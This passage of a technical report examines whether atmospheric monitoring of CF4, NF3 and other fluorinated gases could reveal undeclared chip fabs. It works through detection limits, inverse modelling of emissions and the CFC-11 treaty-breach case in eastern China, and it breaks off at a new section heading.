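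The atmospheric concentration of NF3 was 1.44 ppt in 2016 and has nearly tripled since. An increase of 0.35 ppt a year requires global emissions of about 4,400 tonnes a year. Fab 8 reported emitting 0.34 tonnes. Some plants must therefore emit far more NF3 than Fab 8, and they would be easier to detect.

### What counts as a detection

AGAGE separates pollution from background with a statistical rule described by Western and colleagues. For each day, the software fits a smooth curve through the daily minimum readings from the surrounding 121 days. It subtracts this curve from the readings, finds the median of the remaining values, and measures scatter using only the values below the median, because pollution can only raise readings. A value counts as pollution if it exceeds the median by more than three times this scatter. The software then repeats the calculation without the polluted readings.

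If the air were steady, the scatter would equal the instrument's precision, which is 0.14 ppt for CF4. The threshold would then be three times that, or about 0.4 ppt. At this threshold, a station taking 12 samples a day would still have about six false alarms a year by chance alone. A single reading just above the threshold is therefore weak evidence, while several in a row are much stronger.

The detection limit is the smallest release, in tonnes a year, that would lift the reading above this threshold. It depends on how much the air dilutes the gas on its way to the station. Stronger wind dilutes it more, because each second's release spreads into a longer stretch of air. The plume also widens as it travels, and turbulence mixes it upwards through the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The depth of this layer, the mixing height, is often 1 to 2 km on a sunny day but can be less than 200 metres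 on a clear night.

### A simple estimate

A rough calculation can combine these factors. Suppose that the gas spreads evenly across the plume and up to the mixing height. Then:

enhancement = Q / (u × w × h)

- Q is the emission rate.
- u is the wind speed, here 5 metres a second.
- w is the width of the plume, here one fifth of the distance it has travelled.
- h is the mixing height, here 1 km.

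This rough estimate does not come from a published study. It gives a mass of gas per cubic metre of air, which can be converted to parts per trillion (ppt) using the molecular weights of the gas and of air.

Fab 8's 9.09 tonnes of CF4 a year amount to 0.29 grams a second. At 100 km downwind, the plume is 20 km wide, and 100 million cubic metres of air pass through its cross-section every second. The release therefore adds 2.9 billionths of a gram of CF4 to each cubic metre, or 0.8 ppt. The next table gives the results of the same calculation for the other gases, with the threshold for each set at three times the measurement precision.

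| Gas | Enhancement from Fab 8 at 100 km (ppt) | Threshold (ppt) | Detection limit at 100 km (tonnes a year) | Fab 8's release (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| NF3 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| C2F6 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| SF6 | 0.0003 | 0.22 | 4.3 | 0.005 |

The Medusa can detect a smaller tonnage of NF3 than of CF4, even though NF3 is harder to measure, because the background of NF3 is so low that an error of 1.5 per cent is still a small amount of gas. NF3 is not a useful tracer for Fab 8, however, because the fab destroys nearly all of it. Without abatement, the fab would release about six tonnes of NF3 a year, and the enhancement at 100 km would be 0.6 ppt, three times the detection limit. The station could then detect both NF3 and CF4. It could not detect C2F6 or SF6 from a fab like this one, which would have to release nearly 40 times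 as much C2F6, or over 800 times as much SF6, to reach the detection limit.

For CF4, the estimate changes with distance as follows.

| Distance | Enhancement, Fab 8 as reported (ppt) | Enhancement, 99% of CF4 destroyed (ppt) | Detection limit (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 3.1 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 0.8 | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| 500 km | 0.16 | 0.004 | 24 |

The plume from Fab 8 as it runs today would be obvious at 25 km, but at 500 km it would only be about as large as the instrument's random error. With 99 per cent of the gas destroyed, the enhancement would be below the threshold at all three distances, and at 500 km it would be about a thirtieth of the random error.

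In this formula, the smallest detectable release rises in proportion to distance, so the formula also gives how far away a station could detect each of the hypothetical undeclared fabs. A fab making 5,000 wafers a month with Fab 8's abatement would release 1.7 tonnes of CF4 a year and be detectable from up to about 35 km away. One making 50,000 wafers a month and destroying 99 per cent of its CF4 would be detectable from up to about 10 km. With no abatement, the same fab would in principle be detectable from up to 1,000 km.

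An abatement failure could reveal a fab that normally emits too little to detect. If a fab the size of Fab 8 lost all its abatement for a week, the enhancement would rise to about 2 ppt at 100 km and 0.4 ppt at 500 km. A distant station might then get a few readings at the threshold if the wind blew towards it that week.

### Averaging many readings

A station can detect smaller releases by averaging readings, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number averaged. Seven readings in the plume would be enough to make Fab 8's 0.16 ppt at 500 km just detectable.

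The number of useful readings depends on the wind. A plume one fifth as wide as its distance from the fab covers about a thirtieth of the compass. If the wind blew equally often from every direction, a station would be in the plume for about 12 days a year and take roughly 140 samples of it. A weekly flask programme would sample the plume once or twice a year. Averaging 140 Medusa samples would cut the random error for CF4 from 0.14 to about 0.01 ppt, and the detection limit at 100 km from 4.8 to about 0.4 tonnes a year. Emissions from a fab of Fab 8's size that destroyed 99 per cent of its CF4 would still be slightly below this limit.

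In practice, averaging would help less than this, because analysts would have to know the CF4 background to about one part in 8,000, and it varies by more than that. Air that reaches Gosan from the south in summer contains less CF4 than northern air, because most emissions are in the northern hemisphere. Arnold, Manning and colleagues therefore had to adjust the background for the direction from which the air entered East Asia. Most of their adjustments were no more than 1 per cent, but 1 per cent of the CF4 background is about 0.9 ppt, more than Fab 8's plume at 100 km. The adjustments were also uncertain, often by about another 1 per cent.

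Repeated measurements don't remove errors of this kind. If the wind that blows from the fab also tends to bring air from an industrial region, the average will include that region's pollution. A second station upwind of the suspected site could measure the incoming air directly, but according to the formula, the two stations would have to agree to within a few hundredths of a ppt to detect a well-run fab. Western and colleagues also warn that AGAGE's statistical rule can be unreliable at heavily polluted sites and at those with monsoons, which include some of the sites where an inspector would most want to use it.

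### Where the estimate breaks down

Within about 20 km of the fab, the gas has often not had time to mix up to a height of 1 km. Mixing can take about an hour even on a sunny day, and a 5 m/s wind carries the plume 18 km in that time. A station at ground level might measure several times the predicted enhancement, or nothing if the plume passes overhead. The 5 km range for a fab with 99 per cent destruction is therefore especially rough, and probably too short on days when the plume stays near the ground.

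Weather matters just as much. If the wind dropped to 2 m/s on a clear night and the mixing height fell to 200 metres, the formula would give nearly 40 ppt for Fab 8 at 25 km, instead of 3. In those conditions, even a fab that destroyed 99 per cent of its CF4 would produce about 1 ppt, well above the threshold. Still nights therefore offer the best chance of detecting a small release nearby.

Weather models are also least reliable on these calm nights, when the mixing height is shallow. A small error in a shallow mixing height causes a large error in the calculated dilution, so Arnold, Manning and colleagues gave such readings from Gosan less weight. In their work on German SF6 emissions, Engel and Meixner discarded readings when the modelled mixing height was below 200 metres or the wind was below 1.5 m/s, to keep very local effects out of a regional estimate. An inspector looking for a hidden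 fab might want exactly those readings, but could learn little from them about how much gas the source releases or where it is.

At 500 km, the plume has been travelling for more than a day. The wind has probably changed direction, and when the mixing height falls in the evening, some of the gas stays above it. By then the plume may have broken into patches, some much more concentrated than the formula predicts and others much less. It will also have passed over other sources. Assuming a smooth plume 100 km wide gives a fair guess at the average but describes individual days poorly.

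Measurements at the Taunus Observatory provide a rough check on the formula. The station occasionally records SF6 enhancements above 10 ppt, probably in large part from a source in south-west Germany that emits about 30 tonnes a year. For a source of that size about 125 km away, the formula gives 1.2 ppt. Shallow mixing, bursts of emission or other sources closer to the station could explain the difference. The highest readings in a long record can therefore be many times the estimate, which helps detection, although an operator with steady emissions would produce fewer such readings.

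### The NF3 record near Frankfurt

The same observatory has also looked for NF3 in a country with declared fabs. Goethe University Frankfurt installed a Medusa there, on the mountain Kleiner Feldberg, and began measuring NF3 on 5 February 2023. Engel and Meixner report that the background rose from 3.3 ppt to about 4.2 ppt by mid-2025, in line with the global increase.

In all that time, Engel and Meixner found only three significant NF3 spikes. Two samples on 5 May 2023 were about 0.3 and 0.5 ppt above the background, three samples were high on the night of 18 to 19 January 2024, and one sample in March 2025 was about 0.4 ppt above the background. That makes six samples out of a possible total of well over 10,000. By contrast, 18 per cent of the SF6 readings in the station's record are classed as pollution. Engel and Meixner saw no obvious pattern in where the air had come from during the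 three NF3 events, and judged that there were too few events to estimate emissions reliably.

The spikes were real signals, since even 0.3 ppt is about five times the instrument's typical error. But their size doesn't show how large the sources were. On the assumptions above, a steady source 100 km away would have to release nearly five tonnes a year to produce 0.5 ppt, but a much smaller source could do so on a still night, and so could a brief leak.

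This record is weak evidence that a modern station can't detect fabs, because the observatory is poorly placed to detect Germany's main cluster of them. That cluster is in Dresden, where GlobalFoundries, Infineon and Bosch all have fabs. Dresden is about 385 km east-north-east of the observatory, and the prevailing winds over central Germany come from the west and south-west, so they usually carry Dresden's emissions away from the station, towards Poland and the Czech Republic.

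Even with an east wind, the station would probably not detect NF3 from the Dresden fabs. At 385 km, the formula gives a detection limit of about seven tonnes a year, roughly what 20 fabs like Fab 8 emit. If the Dresden fabs control their NF3 about as well as Fab 8, the record should be almost empty. Bosch also makes chips in Reutlingen, about 200 km to the south, but the limit at that distance is still between three and four tonnes a year.

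Engel and Meixner conclude that NF3 sources are quite small in the region the station is sensitive to. The German Environment Agency's *F-gases*, a press release about their project, extends this to regional sources in Germany as a whole. The narrower conclusion is safer, since the station rarely samples air from Dresden. Still, the station's record shows that an excellent instrument can run for more than two years in a country with a large chip industry without producing a usable estimate of the country's NF3 emissions. We can't infer from it how well a station 50 km downwind of Dresden would do.

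CF4 would be a better test. Based on Fab 8's figures, each Dresden fab of that size would add about 0.2 ppt at the observatory when the wind blew from Dresden, so two or three together could exceed the threshold. The project covered only SF6 and NF3, but the Medusa can measure CF4 in the same air samples. Comparing readings from east winds with those from west winds would show whether the Dresden cluster is detectable from 385 km away.

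## How air measurements are turned into a map of sources

Analysts trace a gas to its source with an inversion, a calculation that finds the pattern of emissions that best explains the measurements, given the winds. Inversions using one station have produced a good estimate of total emissions from a country a few hundred kilometres away and shown roughly which part of it emits most. They have been much less precise than would be needed to identify an address. On the best-known map of CF4 in East Asia, the smallest area the calculation could distinguish was about 3,300 square kilometres.

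### From readings to emissions

The first step is to subtract the background from each reading. Any error in the background carries over into the estimated emissions. Arnold and colleagues, who made the East Asian map from measurements at Gosan, started with measurements of clean Atlantic air at Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland. They then used the inversion to adjust this background for wind direction, with one adjustment for each of 11 parts of the model region's edge. Vojta, Plach and colleagues, in *A global re-analysis of regionally resolved emissions and atmospheric mole fractions*, instead took the background for SF6 from a three-dimensional simulation of the whole atmosphere, which they nudged towards measurements.

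The next step is to work out where the air in each sample has been. Arnold and colleagues used NAME, a transport model from the UK Met Office. For each hour of measurements, NAME releases 5,000 virtual particles at the station and carries them backwards through the winds of a weather model for 30 days. A particle in the lowest 40 metres over some place could have picked up gas released there, so NAME adds up the time particles spend near the ground in each cell of a grid. The result is the sample's footprint, a map showing how much a given release in each cell would raise the reading. One backward run covers every possible source, whereas running the model forwards would take a separate run for every place where a fab might be.

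The footprints link the readings to the emissions in one equation:

y = Hx + error

- y is the list of enhancements, one for each sample.
- x is the list of unknown emissions, one for each region on the map.
- H is a table of footprints, with a row for each sample and a column for each region.
- The error covers both the instrument and the transport model.

Usually many different maps fit the readings almost equally well, and some of them are absurd. Analysts therefore add a prior, an estimate of the emissions made before using the measurements, and look for the x that gives the lowest value of a cost function:

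C = (Hx − y)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Hx − y) + (x − xₚ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − xₚ)

- C is the cost, a single number.
- Hx − y is the difference between the modelled and measured enhancements.
- R holds the uncertainty of each reading, including the error of the transport model.
- xₚ is the prior.
- B holds the uncertainty of the prior, and can also specify that errors in neighbouring regions tend to go together.
- ᵀ and ⁻¹ are the matrix operations of transposing and inverting.

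If all the errors are independent, this is a sum of squares. Each term is either a sample's mismatch or a region's departure from the prior, divided by its uncertainty and squared. A small R makes the answer follow the measurements, and a small B keeps it close to the prior. Arnold and colleagues also required every emission to be zero or more.

The choice of R matters a lot for a hidden fab, because a plume that the instrument can easily detect may still be too weak to affect the map. The Medusa measures CF4 to about 0.14 ppt, and Fab 8 would add 0.8 ppt at 100 km. But *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions* (Püschel, Vojta and colleagues, 2025) gave most readings an uncertainty of 2.0 ppt to allow for errors in the modelled transport. That study was global and used a coarse grid, so a model built for one region could justify a smaller figure.

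### A toy example with two regions

Suppose a station has one industrial region 100 km to the north and another 500 km to the west. When the wind blows straight from a region to the station, each tonne of CF4 the region releases per year raises the reading by 0.1 ppt for the near region and 0.02 ppt for the far one. Both figures are close to what the dilution formula gives for those distances. The background is 92.0 ppt, and the station takes three samples.

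| Sample | Wind | Reading (ppt) | Enhancement (ppt) | Footprint, near region (ppt per tonne a year) | Footprint, far region (ppt per tonne a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the north | 93.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | From the west | 92.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Shifting between the two | 93.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Sample 1 contains gas only from the near region, which must therefore release 1.0 / 0.10 = 10 tonnes a year. The change of wind lets us calculate the far region's emissions separately, and sample 2 gives 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 tonnes a year. Those emissions would produce 0.9 ppt in sample 3, slightly less than the station measured, so no pair of values fits all three samples exactly. If we leave out the prior and take the uncertainty of each reading as 0.14 ppt, C is lowest at 10.3 tonnes for the near region and 41.7 tonnes for the far region. These values spread the mismatch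 over the three samples and reduce C from 0.51 to 0.34.

If the far region were instead due north, directly behind the near one, air from the north would cross both. Every such sample would have the same footprint, 0.10 for the near region and 0.02 for the far one. An enhancement of 1.0 ppt could then come from 10 tonnes a year nearby, 50 tonnes a year far away, or any mixture in between. More samples in the same wind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because each would give the same equation.

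The prior then determines the answer. If the analyst expects 5 tonnes from each region, give or take 10, the single reading of 1.0 ppt leads to estimates of 8.8 tonnes for the near region and 5.8 for the far one, about 15 in total. If the analyst instead trusts the near figure to within 1 tonne but thinks the far one could be wrong by 100, the same reading leads to 5 and 25 tonnes, which doubles the total to about 30.

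A second station 100 km beyond the far region would show which region the gas comes from. When the wind reversed, it would measure 0.2 ppt above the background if the region nearer the first station had emitted 10 tonnes, and 5 ppt above it if the far region had emitted 50 tonnes.

### Mapping East Asia from one station

Arnold and colleagues had measurements from only one station, Gosan. They ran a separate inversion for each year, using CF4 readings from 2008 to 2015 and NF3 readings from 2014 and 2015. They assumed that emissions were constant throughout each year. This suits a fab that operates steadily, but a week-long abatement failure would appear only as a few samples that fit badly.

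They deliberately made the prior weak. It came from EDGAR, a global inventory of emissions, but they spread each country's total evenly over its land, which removed any information about where in the country the factories were. They then tried uncertainties from 1 to 10,000 times the prior emission in each cell. At 10 times, the prior still constrained the results. From 100 times upwards, the results hardly changed, which showed that the measurements were determining them.

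A flat prior is the right design for a search because it doesn't favour places where industry is already known. The more usual approach, setting the uncertainty in each cell as a percentage of its emissions in the inventory, works badly for finding a secret site. Vojta, Plach and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying European SF6 emissions from 2005 to 2021*, used 50 per cent with a small minimum, which comes to about 0.4 kg of SF6 a year for one of their grid cells in central Europe. If the inventory listed almost nothing in a cell, the calculation would heavily penalise putting a tonne there and would tend to assign the gas to nearby cells with known emissions. Raising the minimum makes hidden sources more likely to appear, but at the highest value they tried, about 200 kg a year in each cell, the whole map became noisy.

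Arnold and colleagues started with about 100 regions, making them small where Gosan is most sensitive to emissions and large elsewhere. They then repeatedly chose a region with high emissions and a strong influence on the readings, split it in two, and ran the inversion again. After 50 splits they had about 150 regions. No region could be smaller than four cells of the transport model's grid, or 3,300 square kilometres.

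The method worked best for South Korea. For 2015, it gave NF3 emissions of 600 ± 70 tonnes. In the CF4 maps, most of the country's emissions came from its north-west quadrant in every year except 2008. The same two areas there stood out in 2013, 2014 and 2015, with fairly low uncertainty. Because each year's inversion used different measurements, this agreement is good evidence that the hotspot is real. Arnold and colleagues presume that it comes from the chip industry, and the area contains several large Samsung and SK Hynix fabs, which are more than 400 km from Gosan.

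NF3 had a different pattern, with emissions in the east and on the south-east coast. The coastal signal matched the location of a plant at Ulsan that makes NF3. This is the closest the study came to identifying a single site, and the evidence is only a match between a patch on the map and a factory the researchers already knew about. They add that they could attribute the signal to production only if the plant were far enough from users of NF3.

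Even these good results are too uncertain for one extra fab the size of Fab 8 to show up in a national total. The uncertainty in South Korea's NF3 total is about 200 times what Fab 8 reported releasing in 2024. For CF4, the South Korean estimate was 360 ± 110 tonnes, and the 110-tonne uncertainty equals the CF4 emissions of 12 plants like Fab 8.

### Where the map failed

Measurements from Gosan were not enough to produce a usable map of emissions within China. The inversion for 2015 placed the largest CF4 emissions between 35 and 38 degrees north, but the uncertainty in each area was so large that Arnold and colleagues warned against interpreting the hotspots. For NF3, they could conclude little more than that some emissions came from China.

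They also tried the method on HFC-23 from refrigerant factories. Their totals for China were within 10 per cent of those from an earlier three-station study for 2008, and within 22 per cent for 2012. The maps correctly put most of the emissions in the far east of the country, but the pattern changed so much from year to year that they could not locate the sources more precisely, even though the factories together emitted thousands of tonnes a year.

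The results were worse for Taiwan, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of fabs. Arnold and colleagues could conclude only that its CF4 emissions were probably below 500 tonnes a year, a limit high enough to include more than 50 plants like Fab 8. The maps for 2008 and 2013 showed emissions in southern China that may have come from Taiwan.

The CF4 estimate for China in 2012 shows how the method can fail. In five of the eight years the estimate was between 4,000 and 4,700 tonnes, but for 2012 it was 8,250 ± 2,590 tonnes. This would have been 74 per cent of the world's emissions, up from 45 per cent or less in the years before, but the global background showed no such jump. Arnold and colleagues think the inversion most likely assigned gas from a nearby part of China to a more distant part, as in the toy example, and so needed a larger release to explain the same readings.

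The stated uncertainty did not reveal the error, since even its lower end was well above the usual range. The researchers recognised the error only because the world total is known independently. An inspector could not check a false hotspot of ten tonnes this way, because it is far too small to conflict with the world total.

Püschel and colleagues have since built that check into the calculation. After running their inversion with data from 52 stations, they adjust the estimated emissions to add up to roughly the known world total, making the largest changes where the results are least certain. This makes the estimates for poorly monitored regions more stable, but it can't show which site within a region is responsible. Some results also remain doubtful. For example, the team suspects that an apparent rise in American CF4 emissions in 2022 and 2023 is an artefact of missing data from elsewhere.

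### More stations and finer winds

Researchers have used stations inside China to make the map they could not make from Gosan. Weng, An and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, used nine of these stations and found large NF3 emissions in the Pearl and Yangtze River deltas and Hubei, which have established chip industries, and also in Hebei, Henan and Shandong. They estimated the national total to within about 10 per cent. With the same network, An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, found substantial CF4 emissions in the less populated west, probably from aluminium smelters. Both studies locate emissions only to a province or larger region, which would leave inspectors a huge area to search.

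De Longueville, Melo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a few extra stations add. In *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models*, they mapped refrigerant gases with eleven stations, then repeated the calculation without the four newest. The new station in Sicily made the island's emissions detectable and Naples stand out more clearly. Adding stations in Hungary and on the Zugspitze, a mountain in southern Germany, made Vienna visible as a distinct source. But refrigerants leak steadily from millions of appliances, so the source is a whole city. The team had much more trouble with HFC-23, whose emissions can be sporadic and confined to a few sites. A fab's emissions are just as localised, though probably steadier.

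Better wind data also help. The weather data behind the Gosan study had a grid spacing of about 40 km at first and 17 km by the end, too coarse to represent most valleys. Katharopoulos, Rust and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of transport model resolution and a priori assumptions on inverse modeling*, compared grids of 7 km and 1 km over Switzerland, where the main Alpine valleys are typically 4 to 8 km wide. They also added measurements from two tall towers. The finer grid and the tower measurements both helped locate emissions more accurately. The finer grid also raised the estimated totals of four gases by 20 to 40 per cent, bringing them closer to the national inventory. That agreement doesn't prove the new totals are right, but the size of the change shows how much an estimate can depend on the wind data alone.

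### Running the inversion many times

An inversion calculates its own uncertainty assuming that R, B and the other settings are correct. The Chinese CF4 estimate for 2012 shows how misleading the result can be. A better test is to change the settings and see which findings still hold.

Vojta and colleagues tested how much the choice of inversion settings affects estimates of European SF6 emissions. They varied one setting at a time in 986 inversions, then combined settings at random in another 1,003. The spread of the results was much wider than the uncertainty calculated in a single inversion. The choice of settings made little difference in regions with many stations, and estimates for Britain became much more stable after it added four stations between 2012 and 2014.

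One of the most influential settings was the correlation length, the distance over which errors in the prior tend to vary together. With no correlation, the data cannot determine all the unknowns. With a length of 500 km or more, the map loses its regional detail. Vojta and colleagues recommend about 250 km. This works for national totals, but it tends to spread a correction over a wide area, whereas a fab occupies a single point. A search for fabs would need a shorter length, and therefore more stations to keep the result stable.

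In the same study, Vojta and colleagues tried seven priors, all of which put high emissions in western Germany, especially around Cologne. In every case, adding the measurements lowered the estimate there and raised it substantially in the south-west. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* (2025) used two inversion systems and traced about a third of the country's emissions to one region. An inversion can therefore find emissions that inventories put in the wrong place, provided that stations are dense and the source is large.

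Vojta and colleagues used only one transport model, so their ensemble leaves out an important source of error. De Longueville and colleagues combined two transport models, NAME and FLEXPART, with three inversion systems. For north-western Europe's refrigerant emissions in 2023, the three systems gave an average equivalent to 28.8 ± 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide with NAME and 25.4 ± 1.0 million with FLEXPART. These ranges don't overlap, although both estimates use the same measurements. An inspector should therefore check that a suspected source appears with both models before acting on it.

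Computing time has limited such tests, since a single footprint can take tens of minutes to calculate. Neural networks trained to imitate transport models can now produce one in less than a second, according to *From Regional to Global* (2026), which studies how well they transfer between regions. *Uncertainty assessment in satellite-based greenhouse gas emissions estimates using emulated atmospheric transport* (Clark and Fillola, 2025) applied several such networks together to satellite measurements of methane over Brazil. They were about 1,000 times faster than NAME, and disagreement among the networks indicated which footprints were least reliable. Their speed would make it practical to test a suspected source against thousands of variations. So far the networks reproduce the large-scale shape of a footprint, but locating a fab would depend on the footprint's fine detail. A network trained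 on NAME will also reproduce NAME's mistakes.

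## The CFC-11 case: what was found, and how far it carries over to fabs

Between 2018 and 2021, atmospheric chemists worked out that someone was making the banned gas CFC-11, traced much of the new emission to eastern China, and then saw it disappear. The case is the best evidence that air measurements can expose a treaty breach, but it is weaker evidence that they can reveal an undeclared fab. The rise in eastern China was about 770 times Fab 8's reported CF4 emissions for a year, and the chemists could trace it only to a group of provinces.

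### A gas that stopped falling fast enough

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Emissions continued after that because the gas leaks slowly out of old foam and cooling equipment. The gas still held in these products, called the bank, amounted to about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. As the bank shrank, the concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year.

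Instead, the decline in CFC-11 slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from NOAA's remote sites to show that the global average concentration fell by 2.1 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

A slower fall could mean more emissions or less destruction. Ultraviolet light breaks up CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, so a change in the circulation that carries the gas upward could have the same effect as a new source. Two other observations pointed to emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if a northern source had appeared. After 2012, autumn samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 also began to be high in HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial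 gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Tracing the winds back from Hawaii also led to eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues modeled the atmosphere as three well-mixed boxes and calculated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, from 54,000 to 67,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in circulation might account for up to half of that increase. But no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the wider gap in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres.

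The team also considered innocent explanations. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but slowly. Leaks from the bank of existing CFC-11 could explain the figures only if the yearly leakage rate had doubled in 15 years. The remaining explanation was unreported new production, probably in eastern Asia.

### What people found on the ground

Journalists and campaigners began looking for the source within weeks. In June 2018, the New York Times article *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* described Xingfu, a town in Shandong province with around 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. The owner of one refrigerator factory there said that he and many other small manufacturers had used CFC-11 until recently because it was cheaper, and that nobody had told them it damaged the atmosphere until the previous year.

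The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, followed in July. It contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online business platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that the practice was common across the industry. Later laboratory tests found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

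These interviews showed who was using the gas, what for and why, which air measurements could not. One reason was that the government had restricted HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute, and its price had risen. But the interviews were a poor guide to how much gas was emitted. EIA estimated Chinese emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year by scaling up from what companies said and from market data. It made this estimate after Montzka and colleagues had published theirs, so the agreement between the two is not a blind test.

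Much of the evidence was already public in China. The New York Times found a 2016 report from a Shandong environment office that described "quite vigorous" illegal production, and a court verdict on a plant that made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months before the authorities shut it in 2012. Shandong officials said they had closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical. The air data gave outsiders a reason to read such records.

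### Placing the rise in eastern China

Mauna Loa is thousands of kilometres from the source, too far for its measurements to be used to map the emissions. Two closer stations, Gosan and Hateruma, had also been recording CFC-11. Hateruma is a small Japanese island where the National Institute for Environmental Studies runs an instrument. The spikes in CFC-11 at both stations had grown since 2013.

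Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used both records in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Four research groups each ran an inversion. Rigby and colleagues found that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, where all four inversions showed it. They estimated that it made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and they found no significant increase in any other region that the stations could measure.

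The ± 3,000 is one standard deviation, so the estimate is a little over twice its uncertainty. That alone would be a fairly weak basis for accusing a country. The agreement among four groups adds some support, but less than it seems to, because all four used the same two stations. The global data, the foam samples and the factory owners' accounts did not depend on those stations, and together they make the finding hard to doubt.

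Chinese officials doubted the finding. Caixin reported that the environment ministry said its inspections had found no large-scale illegal use. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration said the estimate could be off by nearly 50 per cent because there were too few stations. That is close to the uncertainty Matthew Rigby and colleagues gave, and the true figure could as easily be higher as lower. Rigby replied that a rise smaller than the stated range could hardly explain the readings.

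Hu Jianxin of Peking University had a better objection. If only a tenth of the CFC-11 escapes when factories make foam, emissions of 7,000 tonnes imply use of 70,000 tonnes, more than China's whole production quota for the legal substitute. It was unclear who would be buying that much. But the figure depends on the share that escapes, and later industry estimates put that share at between a fifth and three fifths during production and foam blowing, which would bring the implied use down to roughly 12,000 to 33,000 tonnes. Yao and Hu both later worked on the Montreal Protocol's own review of the case, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), Yao as an author and Hu as an adviser.

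### China's response

China disputed the scale of the problem but did act against hidden producers. Its own account, *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), circulated by the United Nations Environment Programme, describes three production sites. In July 2018 the environment ministry demolished two of them, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and the other in an idle machinery plant in Henan. In May 2019 the authorities destroyed the third, in a resin maker's unused workshop, also in Henan. They found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 across the three sites, a tiny fraction of what the air data implied.

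None of those sites was in Shandong or Hebei. This does not contradict the maps, because much of the gas escapes where factories use it to blow foam, which may be far from the plant that made it. But an inspector who searched only those two provinces would have missed all three sites. The ministry says it found illegal production through intelligence.

Inspections of CFC-11 users found little. Between August and October 2018, officials visited 1,172 firms, tested products at 394 and fined six. Staff at one factory in Hebei had told EIA that they heard about inspections in advance and hid their materials, so the low count may have more to do with the inspections than with how many firms broke the rules. China also targeted the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. It ordered every plant that produces the chemical as a by-product to install meters, and from June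 2019 it kept inspectors at all 16 plants in two-week shifts. The proposals to control lithography machines likewise target something that chipmakers need.

### The fall in emissions, and what nobody located

Two papers in February 2021 reported that the emissions had dropped again. Montzka led the global study and Sunyoung Park led the regional one, which used Gosan and Hateruma as before. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the results of both, which the table shows in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

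| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure may include 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, and the fall was again mainly in Shandong and Hebei. Park's team found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, which plants usually make alongside CFC-11, had risen and fallen in a similar way. Old foam leaks CFC-11 but not carbon tetrachloride, so this is good evidence that factories in the region had been making new CFC-11.

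It is less certain that the scientists' publications caused the fall. Park's team inferred that production dropped during 2017 and 2018, and the first paper appeared only in May 2018. The New York Times reported that China had tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have happened before anyone outside China publicly warned about the emissions. World emissions fell later, between 2018 and 2019, which fits the period of heavy enforcement.

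Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 40 per cent of the global rise in emissions and 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall. The range for the rise runs from a fifth to all of it. NOAA says nobody has identified where the remaining emissions came from, because too much of the world has no monitoring station nearby.

Hu, Montzka and colleagues (2022), in *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*, tried to fill the gap with air samples that research aircraft had collected over the Pacific and Atlantic. They compared samples from 2009–2011 with those from 2016–2018, and combined both with NOAA's regular measurements. Asia as a whole accounted for 86 per cent of the rise (range 59 to 115 per cent). Western and tropical Asia probably contributed, along with eastern China. The ozone assessment from NOAA (2022) and its partners names the Arabian and Indian subcontinents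 as other significant sources. Those areas are much larger than the two provinces identified from measurements at Gosan and Hateruma.

The improvement in China appears to have lasted. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of CFC-12, the usual by-product of CFC-11 production, have kept falling.

### Where a hidden fab would differ

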